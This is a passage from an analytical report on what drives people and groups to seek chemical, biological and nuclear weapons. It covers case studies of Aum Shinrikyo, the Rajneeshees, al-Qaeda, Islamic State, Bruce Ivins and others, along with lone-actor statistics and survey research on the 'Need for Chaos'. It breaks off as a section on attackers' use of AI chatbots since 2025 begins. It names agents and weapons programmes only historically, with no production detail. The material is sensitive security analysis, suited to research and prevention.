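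These studies cover only groups that had already taken up arms. Nearly all such groups say that someone has wronged their people, so grievance can hardly explain why a few sought nerve agents and the rest didn't. Grievance could still be one reason the groups exist. To detect that, researchers would have to compare armed groups with aggrieved communities that never produced one.

Researchers could run a better test on armed groups than one based on national income. The Big Allied and Dangerous dataset has codes that link its groups to Minorities at Risk, a dataset on how governments treat ethnic minorities. Researchers could use the linked data to check whether groups from the worst-treated minorities were more likely to seek CBRN weapons. Ackerman and colleagues' models didn't include this information. The linked data would still show only how a minority was treated, not how angry the group's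 members were about it. Researchers would need interviews or internal documents to study that anger, both from groups that sought these weapons and from similar groups that didn't.

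## What drove Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshees, al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Statistics on countries and groups are weak evidence of how angry a group's leaders were. For a few groups, former members and court cases have provided better evidence. Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in Japan. The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon. Al-Qaeda tried to get almost every kind of CBRN weapon, and Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. All four groups believed that someone had wronged them, but few of the people who planned or made the weapons were poor.

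### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), is the most detailed study of its weapons programmes. It draws on 25 interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Twenty of the interviews were with two men, the doctor Nakagawa Tomomasa and the chemist Tsuchiya Masami, so the study is better evidence about the technical staff than about Aum's leader, Asahara Shoko.

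Asahara had known hardship. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he was the sixth of seven children in a poor family and could see very little. He wanted to study medicine, but universities turned him down, once because of his disability. In 1982 the authorities briefly jailed him and fined him for selling unlicensed remedies, which hurt his pride. However, one of his brothers, who was completely blind, grew up in the same poverty and also went to a school for the blind, but didn't found a violent sect. Asahara was also no longer poor when he sought these weapons. In 1990 Aum could spend about $7 million on an election campaign.

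Asahara's senior technical staff were highly trained, and several gave up good careers to join him. Murai Hideo had studied astrophysics and worked in research at Kobe Steel, but lost interest in the job. Joyu Fumihiro left Japan's space agency after a month. Hayakawa Kiyohide, an engineer, turned down an offer from a well-known Tokyo company to keep running Aum's Osaka branch. Endo Seiichi, who led the biological programme, had done genetic research related to AIDS at Kyoto University. Two of the six leaders whom Danzig and colleagues profile had modest or troubled childhoods. Hayakawa's father was a factory worker, and Joyu's disappeared after his business failed. But unlike Egypt's unemployed engineers, none of the six seems to have joined because he couldn't find suitable work.

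Nakagawa and Tsuchiya had mostly spiritual motives. Nakagawa had fallen into altered states of consciousness that he couldn't explain, and Tsuchiya had been looking for a rational account of his religious feelings since he was young. This fits Kruglanski's idea of a quest for significance better than relative deprivation, because neither man seems to have thought anyone had cheated him.

Aum's own grievance came later. In 1989 a magazine ran a seven-part exposé of the sect, and families who had lost children to it organised against it. Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament in February 1990, and all of them lost. Asahara got 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. The next month he blamed the defeat on a worldwide conspiracy of Freemasons and Jews. He also ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks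 the defeat probably turned Aum from a group that hoped to survive the apocalypse into one that wanted to start it. The World Religions and Spirituality Project describes the first attempted attacks, that spring, as punishment for the voters.

But Aum was violent before it lost the election. In February 1989 its leaders strangled a member who wanted to leave. In November they murdered a lawyer who represented the families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara first asked what the strongest poison was while planning this murder. Joyu told the interviewers that Asahara had already decided in 1989 to hasten the end of the world, and had said that losing the election would be a sign from God to go ahead. If Joyu remembered this correctly some 20 years later, the defeat set off a plan Asahara already had.

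Aum's reasons for using the weapons also kept changing, and resentment of the voters explains only a small part of them. Aum used the weapons against individual critics as well as the public, and the subway attack was probably meant to cause enough chaos to prevent a police raid. Bleek could find no outside event that explained Aum's return to biological weapons in 1992 and attributed it to Asahara's whims.

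Aum bought assault rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, so it didn't turn to poisons for lack of other weapons. Its leaders loved science fiction and also looked into plasma guns, earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. According to Danzig and colleagues, no one in the group openly resisted the move from ordinary weapons to poisons. By then Asahara was teaching that killing someone could save them from bad karma, and the leaders had isolated or killed people who objected. When the lawyer's murder left Nakagawa depressed, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with videos of sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said he came out trusting Asahara more.

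Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum's main technical staff mostly did what they were told. As prisoners, these men had an obvious reason to say so, but they were speaking long after their convictions and often admitted their own responsibility, and other accounts of how Aum worked agree with theirs. If they were telling the truth, the man with the strongest grievance had no scientific training, and the scientists learned whom to hate only after they joined.

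### The Rajneeshees

In 1981 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a huge ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, and built a town on it for several thousand people. Most of the followers were well educated, and the commune was rich enough to give him more than 90 Rolls-Royces.

The Rajneeshees had a specific, local grievance. Neighbours and conservation campaigners argued that state law didn't allow a town on farmland, and they fought the group's town in the courts and before the county government. The Rajneeshees saw this as religious persecution. They had already taken over the council of Antelope, a nearby village, by outvoting its residents, and they wanted to win the November 1984 county election the same way. They brought in thousands of homeless people from other states to vote, but officials made it much harder for newcomers to register.

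That autumn, members of the commune contaminated food with salmonella at restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died. They were testing a plan to keep other voters at home on election day, but later dropped the plan. Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, led the plot, and a nurse who ran the commune's medical services handled the bacteria. People still disagree about whether the guru knew.

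The land dispute explains why the Rajneeshees saw the county's voters as opponents, but the election better explains why they chose bacteria. An outbreak of food poisoning looks natural, so it could lower turnout without anyone suspecting a crime, whereas a shooting or a bomb would have brought the police. When members of Sheela's circle later wanted to kill a federal prosecutor, they bought handguns.

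### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's top leaders ran its most ambitious weapons projects themselves. According to Dass, in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Osama bin Laden, who came from one of the richest families in Saudi Arabia, directed the attempts to buy nuclear material. His deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri, a doctor, took charge of the anthrax project. They found specialists to help, including a physicist and an agronomist who both graduated from the University of Arizona, a microbiologist at a Pakistani research council, and Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army officer with a biochemistry degree from California.

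Not everyone with the right skills was willing to help. After the American invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 ended the anthrax work there, Sufaat tried to restart it in Indonesia. He sought help from a senior militant's relative who worked at a microbiology institute, but the relative refused.

Bin Laden's grievance was political and on behalf of Muslims in general. Asked about such weapons, he told an interviewer, "Our holy land is occupied by Israeli and American forces." Dass divides al-Qaeda's public justifications into three successive phases of self-defence, deterrence and retribution. Bin Laden made six statements on the subject between 1998 and 2002. In two he described the weapons as a deterrent, and in three as a fair response to the killing of Muslims.

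These statements came too late to explain why al-Qaeda started looking for such weapons. The group first tried to buy uranium in late 1993 or early 1994, about five years before bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The most thorough religious argument for using them, a treatise by the Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd, appeared in May 2003, after most of the projects had collapsed. Al-Fahd argued that Muslims could treat America as it had treated them. Al-Qaeda's leaders may still have needed such arguments to persuade followers and donors.

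Deterrence better explains why al-Qaeda wanted more than guns and bombs. The strategist Abu Musab al-Suri wrote in 1999 that the gap in arms between Muslims and their enemies had never been larger, and Dass thinks al-Qaeda's reasoning was rational, not apocalyptic. But deterrence explains the nuclear project much better than the others. Al-Qaeda budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for its project on crude poisons, and one of the camps involved trained four or five people at a time. A project that small could frighten people but hardly deter a superpower. A bluff might have worked better. Aimen Dean, a member of the weapons programme who became a British spy, said al-Qaeda deliberately spread a rumour that it had nuclear warheads.

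American warnings may have influenced the choice of biological weapons. Zawahiri wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons' power only after the Americans repeatedly said that they were easy to make. After Aum's biological attacks failed, Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to trick groups like his into wasting their time. George Tenet, the former CIA director, suggested that Aum's subway attack had made al-Qaeda interested in such weapons, but al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium more than a year before that attack.

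### Islamic State

Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which wanted scientists long before it controlled a city. In a 2006 recording, the branch's leader, Abu Hamza al-Muhajir, asked chemists, physicists and especially nuclear scientists to join and called American bases a good place to test their weapons.

Islamic State's leaders had a grievance that closely fits the definition of relative deprivation. Sunni Arabs had dominated Iraq's government and army until the American invasion of 2003, and many then lost their positions to a state led by Shiite parties. Several of the group's commanders were former officers of Saddam Hussein's army. These men had lost rank and salaries they thought were rightfully theirs, but they didn't come from among the poorest Iraqis.

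Some of the technical staff came from the old state too. Abu Malik, who was killed in an American air strike in January 2015, had worked in Saddam's chemical weapons programme. Suleiman al-Afari, a geologist at an Iraqi ministry, said after his capture that he had helped make mustard gas because Islamic State had become the government and he wanted to keep getting paid. If that was his reason, he is the clearest example in these four groups of someone who worked on such a weapon for economic reasons. But as a prisoner he had reason to make his motives sound ordinary, and refusing the work could have been dangerous.

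The timing of the attacks is the best evidence that they depended on more than grievance. Sunni resentment was strong from 2003 onwards, and al-Fahd's religious ruling permitting such weapons was available from the same year, but chemical attacks came in two bursts, in 2007 and from 2014 to 2017. The second began after Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, along with its university laboratories, industrial chemicals and trained staff, and ended as the group lost its territory. Losing Mosul can't have made its members feel less wronged, but it did take away their workshops and the front lines where they had used the weapons.

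Grievance could still have affected the timing indirectly. Resentment of the Baghdad government grew in 2013, when security forces attacked Sunni protest camps, and this made it easier for Islamic State to take Mosul. Its fighters then used chemical weapons alongside guns and bombs in a ground war. This purpose was very different from al-Qaeda's aim of deterring the United States, even though the two groups shared a history and many religious arguments.

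### Supporters to lose

Most aggrieved groups never seek chemical or biological weapons. For *Toxic Terror* (2000), Jonathan Tucker asked specialists to study twelve groups and individuals that had sought or used such weapons between 1945 and 1998. In his view, separatists and revolutionaries had generally avoided them because they want concessions or public sympathy. An indiscriminate attack could kill their own supporters, put off future ones, and provoke the government into destroying the group. Members who object on moral grounds might also leave and become informants. Ackerman and colleagues quote a similar point from the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who said in 1975 that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching and listening, not a lot of people dead".

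The historical claim is too strong. In START's database, ethnonationalists account for the second most CBRN events, after Islamists. But many of those events were plots or small poisonings, and Tucker's reasoning applies best to attacks meant to kill many people.

Groups with no supporters to worry about should be less restrained. Tucker's article *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999) includes this among six traits of people who sought biological weapons:

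- charismatic leadership
- no outside constituency, meaning no wider public whose support they need
- an apocalyptic ideology
- being a loner or a splinter group
- a sense of paranoia and grandiosity
- defensive aggression, or violence against a perceived threat

Aum and the Rajneeshees each had five of the six, while the Weather Underground in the United States and the Red Army Faction in West Germany each had two. These two left-wing groups serve as a small comparison group because stories that they had sought biological weapons were apparently untrue.

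The comparison partly shares the weakness of studies that look only at attackers. It covers five real cases and two false ones, all already well known to researchers. Judging traits such as paranoia is also subjective, and someone who knows that a sect made nerve gas is more likely to see its leader as paranoid. Plenty of harmless sects have a charismatic leader who expects the world to end, so a fair test would need people to rate many ordinary sects without knowing which had sought weapons.

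Al-Qaeda fits the list less well. Bin Laden wanted foreign troops to leave, which is a political goal, though Tucker discusses him as part of a supposed "new breed" of terrorists without clear political goals. Al-Qaeda also had an outside constituency. Its leaders would hardly have spent so much effort justifying these weapons to Muslims if they hadn't cared what Muslims thought.

Islamic State also had a constituency, since it governed millions of people. It was more apocalyptic than al-Qaeda, but its choice of targets may have mattered more. It mostly used chemical weapons against people whose support it didn't want, such as Kurdish troops and Shiite villagers. So the restraint Tucker describes probably depends less on whether a group has supporters than on whether the attack would hurt or disgust them.

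This also suggests that Aum's election defeat removed a restraint on Asahara as well as giving him a grievance. As long as he hoped to win over the Japanese public, he had a reason not to kill them at random. After the vote he lost that hope and told his followers that most people were beyond saving. The evidence can't show whether the grievance or the loss of restraint mattered more.

The Zapatistas and the Lord's Resistance Army were both poor and aggrieved, but neither is known to have sought chemical or biological weapons. Tucker's traits help explain this for the Zapatistas, indigenous farmers who rebelled in southern Mexico in 1994 over land and poverty, because they depended heavily on sympathy at home and abroad. The traits explain it less well for the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, whose leader, Joseph Kony, claimed that spirits spoke through him. His fighters mutilated and kidnapped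 the people they said they were defending, so they had little support left to lose.

Two examples can't settle the matter, because few armed groups of any kind seek these weapons. But Kony's group suggests that Tucker's traits aren't enough without people who know some science. Many of its fighters were children it had abducted from poor villages, and it had no equivalent of Aum's chemists.

### Where grievance fits and deprivation doesn't

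Grievance explains the choice of enemy well in all four groups, but it explains the choice of weapon poorly. The Rajneeshees attacked the voters of a county that was trying to close their town, and al-Qaeda wanted weapons to use against or deter the country it blamed for the suffering of Muslims. Aum's case is less simple, because it had started killing before Japanese voters rejected it, and much of the persecution it complained of was imaginary. The choice of weapon had more to do with secrecy for the Rajneeshees, a love of futuristic technology for Aum, the wish to match a superpower for al-Qaeda, and resources captured in Iraq for Islamic State.

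Ackerman and colleagues call chemical and biological terrorism "first and foremost" a problem of demand, since the materials don't matter if no violent group wants them. That is true, but demand also achieves little without the means to act on it. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch was appealing for scientists eight years before its successor, Islamic State, took Mosul, but it produced little beyond crude chlorine bombs.

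In these groups, the people with the grievance were often not the people with the skills. Asahara couldn't have made sarin himself, and Tsuchiya would probably never have planned an attack on the subway. A person acting alone needs both the motive and the ability, but an organisation can find them in different people, recruited through faith, pay or fear. A search for chemists with grievances would probably have missed most of Aum's technical staff before they joined.

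Deprivation is a poor explanation for what the planners did. Asahara is the only leading figure in the four groups who clearly grew up poor and disadvantaged, and he had money by the time he wanted weapons. Bin Laden was rich, Zawahiri was a doctor, and the Rajneeshees had a prosperous commune. Even al-Afari, who said he needed his salary, was an educated civil servant.

However, this is partly because poor groups rarely get far enough for anyone to study them. A weapons programme needs money and trained people, so the best-documented programmes belong to groups that had both. A poor militia that wanted nerve gas but never found a chemist would probably leave no record of it. These four groups show that people can pursue such weapons without being deprived, but they don't show whether deprivation makes people more likely to want them.

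## Lone attackers, insiders and people who want mass destruction

Lone offenders are a better test than organisations of whether grievance or hardship leads people to seek chemical or biological weapons, because someone who acts alone needs both the motive and the skill. Ackerman and colleagues built a database of people and groups that had sought or used these weapons since the start of the twentieth century, leaving out hoaxes and most cases in which someone poisoned a relative or acquaintance. Half of the 215 perpetrators they could identify, counting each organisation as one, were individuals acting alone, as were 57% of the 163 best-documented perpetrators.

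Lone actors look much rarer when researchers count events rather than perpetrators. Binder attributes only about 14% of START's ideological CBRN events to individuals. That count leaves out ordinary criminals and counts an organisation once for each of its events.

Most lone offenders used simple methods. In a talk summarised in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, the researcher Lauren Pinson said they hardly behaved like "the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". Their weapons were cruder than the ones organisations used, and they often had narrow personal aims. But 51% of the events involving lone actors or small cells ended in an attack, compared with 42% of those involving formal organisations.

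Ackerman and colleagues found an even higher success rate, with 60% of their 163 best-documented perpetrators managing to use a chemical or biological agent. The share was 69% for chemical agents and 25% for biological ones. These figures probably overstate how often people succeed, because people who abandon plans they never mentioned leave no trace. Success required only that the agent reach a target and have some measurable effect. More than 90% of the perpetrators killed fewer than five people.

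### Grudges, gain, ideology and illness

START's newer database lists 541 individuals, including members of groups, who sought or used CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024. The table shows their motives.

| Motive | Acted alone | In a small cell | In an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 136 | 36 | 6 |
| Right-wing | 12 | 13 | 31 |
| Islamist | 11 | 42 | 115 |
| Cult | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Other ideologies | 4 | 0 | 62 |
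| Unknown | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 184 | 97 | 260 |

About three-quarters of the people who acted alone were criminals without an ideology, and they also did the most harm. Twelve individuals each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and Binder classes all twelve as criminals.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats from Europe's Garage Extremists* describes far-right CBRN terrorism as mainly the work of lone actors. This could be true of most far-right plots even though only 12 of the 56 right-wing extremists in the table acted alone, because the other 44 may have been involved in only a few plots.

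"Criminal" in this table covers both people with a grudge and people, such as blackmailers, who may only want money. Ackerman and colleagues separated criminal motives from personal or idiosyncratic ones. They found that criminal motives were the most common overall, but personal or idiosyncratic motives were much more common than criminal ones among people who sought biological agents. Grudges may therefore matter more in biological cases, although the personal or idiosyncratic category also includes people with other unusual reasons.

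Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal organisation in Hawaii released chloropicrin, an irritant gas, in rival nightclubs. Its members had easy access to the chemical through the organisation's own termite fumigation company. They stood to gain business by driving away a competitor's customers, so they needed no sense of injustice to motivate the attacks.

A political target doesn't prove that the motive was political. Binder considers four of five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012 purely criminal. In 2013 a Mississippi man mailed ricin to President Obama to frame a local rival, and a Texas woman did the same to frame her husband.

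Mental illness is separate from motive, because someone with depression or schizophrenia may also have a grudge, a cause or debts. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that terrorists had about the same rate of mental disorder as the public. Lone actors had a higher rate than other terrorists, but still broadly in line with the public's.

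Some individual studies report much larger differences. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* cites one in which lone terrorists were 13.5 times as likely as members of terrorist groups to have a history of mental illness. Lone terrorists could still be no more likely than the public to be ill, because groups may turn away unstable volunteers. However, the base-rate study by Clemmow and colleagues found more diagnosed disorders among lone-actor terrorists than in its online sample of the public. The evidence on whether lone attackers are unusually likely to be mentally ill is therefore mixed.

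### Lone attackers with ordinary weapons

Researchers know more about lone attackers who use guns, knives and bombs than about lone poisoners, because there are far more of them. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 mass murderers. Each of the murderers had killed at least four people, and the sample excluded domestic and gang killings.

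The researchers pooled the terrorists and murderers, 183 offenders in all, and used cluster analysis to sort them into groups with similar backgrounds. This produced three groups, which the researchers labelled criminal, stable and unstable.

| | Criminal (64 people) | Stable (55) | Unstable (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions | 100% | 26% | 9% |
| Unemployed | 36% | 11% | 48% |
| Some university education | 13% | 36% | 44% |
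| Chronic stress | 53% | 0% | 92% |
| Mental illness | 41% | 33% | 67% |
| Socially isolated | 22% | 32% | 52% |

Almost half of the terrorists were in the stable group, compared with 19% of the murderers. The unstable group contained 44% of the murderers and 19% of the terrorists. But every group contained both kinds of offender, so you could not tell from someone's background whether he killed for a cause or for personal reasons.

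*From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* examines a man who shot students at Aarhus University in Denmark in 1994. He had several grievances, a deprived background, a history of rejection going back to childhood, an inflated view of himself, violent fantasies and mental health problems. The study couldn't determine how much each of these contributed, so the case could be used to support an explanation based on deprivation, rejection or mental illness.

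*The role of grievance in fatal family violence* describes perceived grievance as a common theme among lone terrorists, people who attack public figures, and school shooters. Many researchers now use the term "lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence" for attacks by all three groups. The term is useful for police who assess threats, because they don't have to decide whether someone's motive is political before taking him seriously. But using it means assuming that grievance drove the attack, although a journalist could find some complaint in almost anyone's life.

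### Work, schooling and poverty

Studies of CBRN offenders contain much more data on schooling than on poverty. Ackerman and colleagues tried to record each person's socio-economic level, but their published results cover sex, age, education and nationality. Of the 74 people whose education they knew, 73% had entered higher education, and 45% had at least started a postgraduate course.

START's newer figures are similar. Of 148 people with known schooling, 105 (71%) had at least some undergraduate education, most commonly in medicine, including pharmacology. The schooling of the other 393 is unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% (if none of them went to university) to 92% (if all of them did). Journalists are more likely to mention that a poisoner has a microbiology degree than that he has no degree, so 71% is probably too high.

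The deadliest lone offenders seem to have been less educated. Binder knows of only one of the twelve with an advanced education and thinks the others probably didn't have one. Killing several people with an easily obtained poison takes much less training than growing and spreading a pathogen.

Unemployment is the one form of hardship that seems more common among lone attackers. Across the table's three groups, about a third of the 183 American terrorists and murderers were unemployed. In Clemmow and colleagues' base-rate study, lone-actor terrorists were also more likely than the public to be out of work, and less likely to have been to university. But members of the public more often reported chronic stress and financial problems. Unemployment may also result from earlier problems, such as anger that leads a man to threaten his colleagues and lose his job, or a serious illness that leaves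 him unable to work.

Grievance is therefore common among lone attackers, but material deprivation does not reliably identify them. Only a third of the 183 offenders were unemployed, and the unstable group had both the highest unemployment and the highest share of people with a university education. Fewer people have sought biological weapons, and we know too little about their incomes to say whether they were poorer than average.

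### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, is the best-known case of a scientist with a professional grievance. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to two senators and several media organisations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, and Ivins alone sent them. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

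Ivins had a long career and a secure profession. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* reports that investigators believed he was motivated by fear that the government was about to end the army's anthrax vaccine programme, on which he had worked for 20 years. The programme recovered after the attacks. The Justice Department also cites public criticism of his work and his feeling that people close to him had abandoned him.

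A panel that reviewed his psychiatric records under a court order concluded that he wanted revenge and "personal and career validation" (Washington Times, 2011). It also found that he had hidden his mental illness on medical forms and that officials hadn't followed up on his troubling behaviour, a failure that became an argument for stricter personnel screening.

If this account is right, Ivins fits Kruglanski's theory that people turn to violence to matter. He would also fit the definition of relative deprivation if he thought his programme deserved support and resented losing it. He doesn't fit an explanation based on poverty.

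Ivins's motive is harder to establish than his access to the spores. Many scientists worry about funding, and investigators looked for his reasons after they suspected him. His lawyer said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything", and Rush Holt, the congressman for the district where the letters were posted, doubted the case would have stood up in court. In 2011 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

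The letters also show how easily an attacker can disguise a motive. The sender wished death to America and Israel and praised Allah. If Ivins wrote the letters, anyone who classified the attack by its message would have counted a dispute over a vaccine programme as Islamist terrorism. The sender warned readers that the letters contained anthrax or told them to take penicillin, which makes more sense if he wanted to cause alarm than if he wanted to kill as many people as possible.

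For years, investigators looked for people with the right skills, access to the strain, links to the area where the letters were posted, suspicious behaviour or a possible motive. They examined more than 1,000 people, including Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute who became widely known as a person of interest in 2002. They later cleared him because he had never had access to the right batch of spores.

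The breakthrough came in 2007, when genetic tests pointed to a single batch that Ivins had made and kept. At most 377 people at his institute had been able to enter the secure laboratories in the two relevant buildings since he made the batch in 1997. Investigators then found that Ivins had spent more than 31 hours in his laboratory on evenings and weekends in September 2001, compared with less than nine hours in total from January to July.

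Information about motive is more useful in such a small group than in a whole population. Suppose that one of the 377 people was guilty and that a fifth of them had a serious grievance. Suppose also that there was an 86% chance that the guilty person had one, which is the share that Corner and Taylor found among violent offenders. By Bayes' theorem, each aggrieved person would have about a 1.1% chance of being guilty, compared with 0.3% before we knew about the grievance. That could help detectives decide whom to interview first, but it depends on knowing that someone in the laboratory has committed a crime. Before an attack, the most likely number of attackers among 377 scientists is zero.

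The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the panel that studied Ivins believes a bioterrorist profile exists. The panel's narrower criticism was that officials ignored specific evidence about Ivins, who had access to anthrax.

### Insiders and other skilled people

An insider is someone who misuses authorised access to dangerous materials, systems or knowledge. Binder writes that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare outside state programmes and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Most people who seek these weapons have little relevant experience.

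Ackerman and colleagues struggled to assess insiders when predicting who would threaten the United States with chemical or biological weapons up to 2022. They scored more than 40 possible adversaries, from al-Qaeda to tax protesters, on 199 indicators of motive and capability. At first they left out disgruntled scientists because these scientists' motives were too varied to score. In the final discussion, several researchers argued for including them, and the team ranked them first for both chemical and biological attacks.

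This ranking was a judgement about skills and access, not evidence that disgruntled scientists often attack people. The word "disgruntled" did little to narrow down which scientists might be dangerous. The team had been unable to say what would motivate a dangerous scientist, only that a scientist with almost any strong motive would be more dangerous than other people.

Some skilled suspects have no special access. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of making ricin as part of a terrorist plot. According to the newspaper Gujarat Samachar, a court refused him bail in August 2026, noting that he had set up a laboratory at home and travelled with an illegal pistol and ammunition. The court also said that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is.

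That ruling was about bail, not guilt. If the accusations are true, the case is another example of an educated professional who turned to a toxin. But it wouldn't be an insider case like Ivins's, because ricin comes from castor beans and the doctor allegedly worked at home. The court inferred bad intentions from what he had done and must have known, without needing to establish any grievance.

### People who want to kill everyone

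Most attackers in this section wanted to hurt particular people, earn money or draw attention to something. A few people want to kill as many as possible, or everyone. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would willingly do so if they had the means, and describes four types:

- apocalyptic terrorists, who think that a catastrophe will bring about a better world or fulfil a prophecy
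- misguided moral actors, such as people who think that ending all life would be good because it would end all suffering
- ecological extremists, who think that humanity is destroying the rest of nature
- idiosyncratic actors, such as some school shooters, who hate people in general or have private reasons

Aum Shinrikyo is an example of the first type. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 was close to the second, because he objected to people being born without their consent.

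Some of these people can want mass destruction without having a grievance, so they matter to the debate over whether grievance predicts misuse. An ecological extremist may believe that humans have wronged other species, rather than him or his group. Someone who wants to end all suffering may blame nobody and even believe that he is helping his victims. Assessors who looked only for resentment could miss him.

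The clearest example of ecological extremism is RISE, a group that two Chicago students, aged 18 and 19, founded in 1971. Seth Carus describes the case in *Toxic Terror*. The students planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with a small chosen group that would live in harmony with nature. They later scaled the plan down to poisoning water supplies. Two recruits reported them to the authorities, and police arrested the founders in January 1972, before they could attack anyone.

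RISE shows that people without an organisation, a fortune or an advanced degree can form such a plan and take some steps towards it. It also shows that recruitment is one of the main obstacles, because the founders needed helpers but the people they approached were likely to be horrified. A person who tells nobody avoids this problem but has to carry out the plan without help.

Idiosyncratic actors are harder to assess, because many people write violent fantasies they never try to carry out. Eric Harris wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill all of mankind, but in 1999 he and another student attacked their own school, Columbine High School in Colorado. One interpretation is that he would have killed far more people if he had known how. Another is that he was mainly angry with the people around him, and writing about mankind made him feel powerful. The attack is consistent with both interpretations,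 but they have very different implications for whether he would have sought a pathogen.

The Southport attack in England in July 2024 is a more recent example. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* describes how the teenage attacker stabbed eleven children and two adults at a dance class, killing three girls. Officials had referred him three times to a government programme to prevent extremism. Prosecutors found no political or religious ideology behind the attack, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer warned afterwards of lone offenders who seemed "fixated on violence for its own sake". Police also discovered that the attacker had made ricin at home, though he did not use it in the attack.

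In 2025 the FBI began to use a category for such people, nihilistic violent extremism. It covers people who commit crimes mainly out of "a hatred of society at large" and want to bring about its collapse through chaos. Investigators can use the category for offenders who don't belong to an established movement, but it could also hide important differences among them. Many of the cases involve 764, an online network whose members coerce children into harming themselves. That crime isn't evidence that the offender would seek a weapon of mass destruction, so a count of nihilistic extremists shouldn't be treated as a count of people who want to kill everyone.

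The FBI's definition still requires a political, social or religious goal, so an attacker who simply enjoys killing might not meet it, even though "nihilistic" seems to describe him well.

### The Need for Chaos

Surveys suggest that a wish for destruction is surprisingly common. One group of political scientists measures what it calls the Need for Chaos with eight statements, including "I think society should be burned to the ground" and "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another statement, similar to RISE's plan, is about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

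In early US results from this research, 24% of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40% said they couldn't help thinking "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions.

*Some People Just Want to Watch the World Burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) examined patterns of answers in large representative surveys from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found evidence of two kinds of people who want chaos. Some want to tear society down to rebuild it, while others seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake. RISE would fit the first kind, and the Southport attacker would fit the second if Starmer was right about him.

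In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) draw on eight studies in the United States to argue that a need for chaos develops when people who care a lot about status feel that society has pushed them aside. Such people might end up higher in a new order if the existing one collapsed. A well-paid person can feel that their status has been lost or blocked as strongly as a poor person can. The researchers found these frustrations in historically privileged groups as well as marginalised ones.

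However, the study measured willingness to share hostile political rumours. A scale that predicts this could be useless for predicting who will try to build a weapon, because building one takes months, requires skill and may kill the person who tries, while sharing a rumour takes seconds and carries little risk.

Agreeing with a statement is also very different from wanting what it describes. Someone who says "let them all burn" about political institutions may mean that he is sick of politicians. Others answer carelessly or for fun. In Clemmow and colleagues' base-rate survey, 12.8% of respondents asked directly said they had expressed a desire to hurt others, and hardly any of them can have been planning an attack.

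The same survey shows how unreliable answers about extremism can be. The researchers gave one group lists of five ordinary statements and asked each person how many applied. A second group got the same lists with one sensitive statement added to each. If people answer honestly and carefully, the second group's average minus the first's is the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. For online contact with extremists, this method gave an estimate of −40%, which is impossible. When the researchers asked a third group directly, 11% said yes.

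Known attackers are very few by comparison. If 24% of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States agreed that society should be burned to the ground, about 62 million people would hold that view. START's database contains 187 people who sought or used CBRN weapons in the United States over more than 90 years, including those who only wanted to poison a few people. Even if the database missed nine out of ten cases, and everyone who acted would have agreed with the statement, more than 30,000 people would still agree with it for each one who acted.

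## Who has used AI to plan attacks since 2025

Since the start of 2025, police and researchers have linked AI chatbots to a small but growing number of attacks and plots. Those involved include a soldier, several teenagers, an al-Qaeda-aligned cell and both factions of an African insurgency. Their motives vary as much as those of earlier attackers, and there is little sign so far that AI has drawn in a new kind of person.

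### Plots by individuals and small cells

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, a systematic count of extremist plots that involved generative AI. It counts at least eleven such plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and analyses twelve. It excludes the much more common use of AI for propaganda because it focuses on how attackers prepare.

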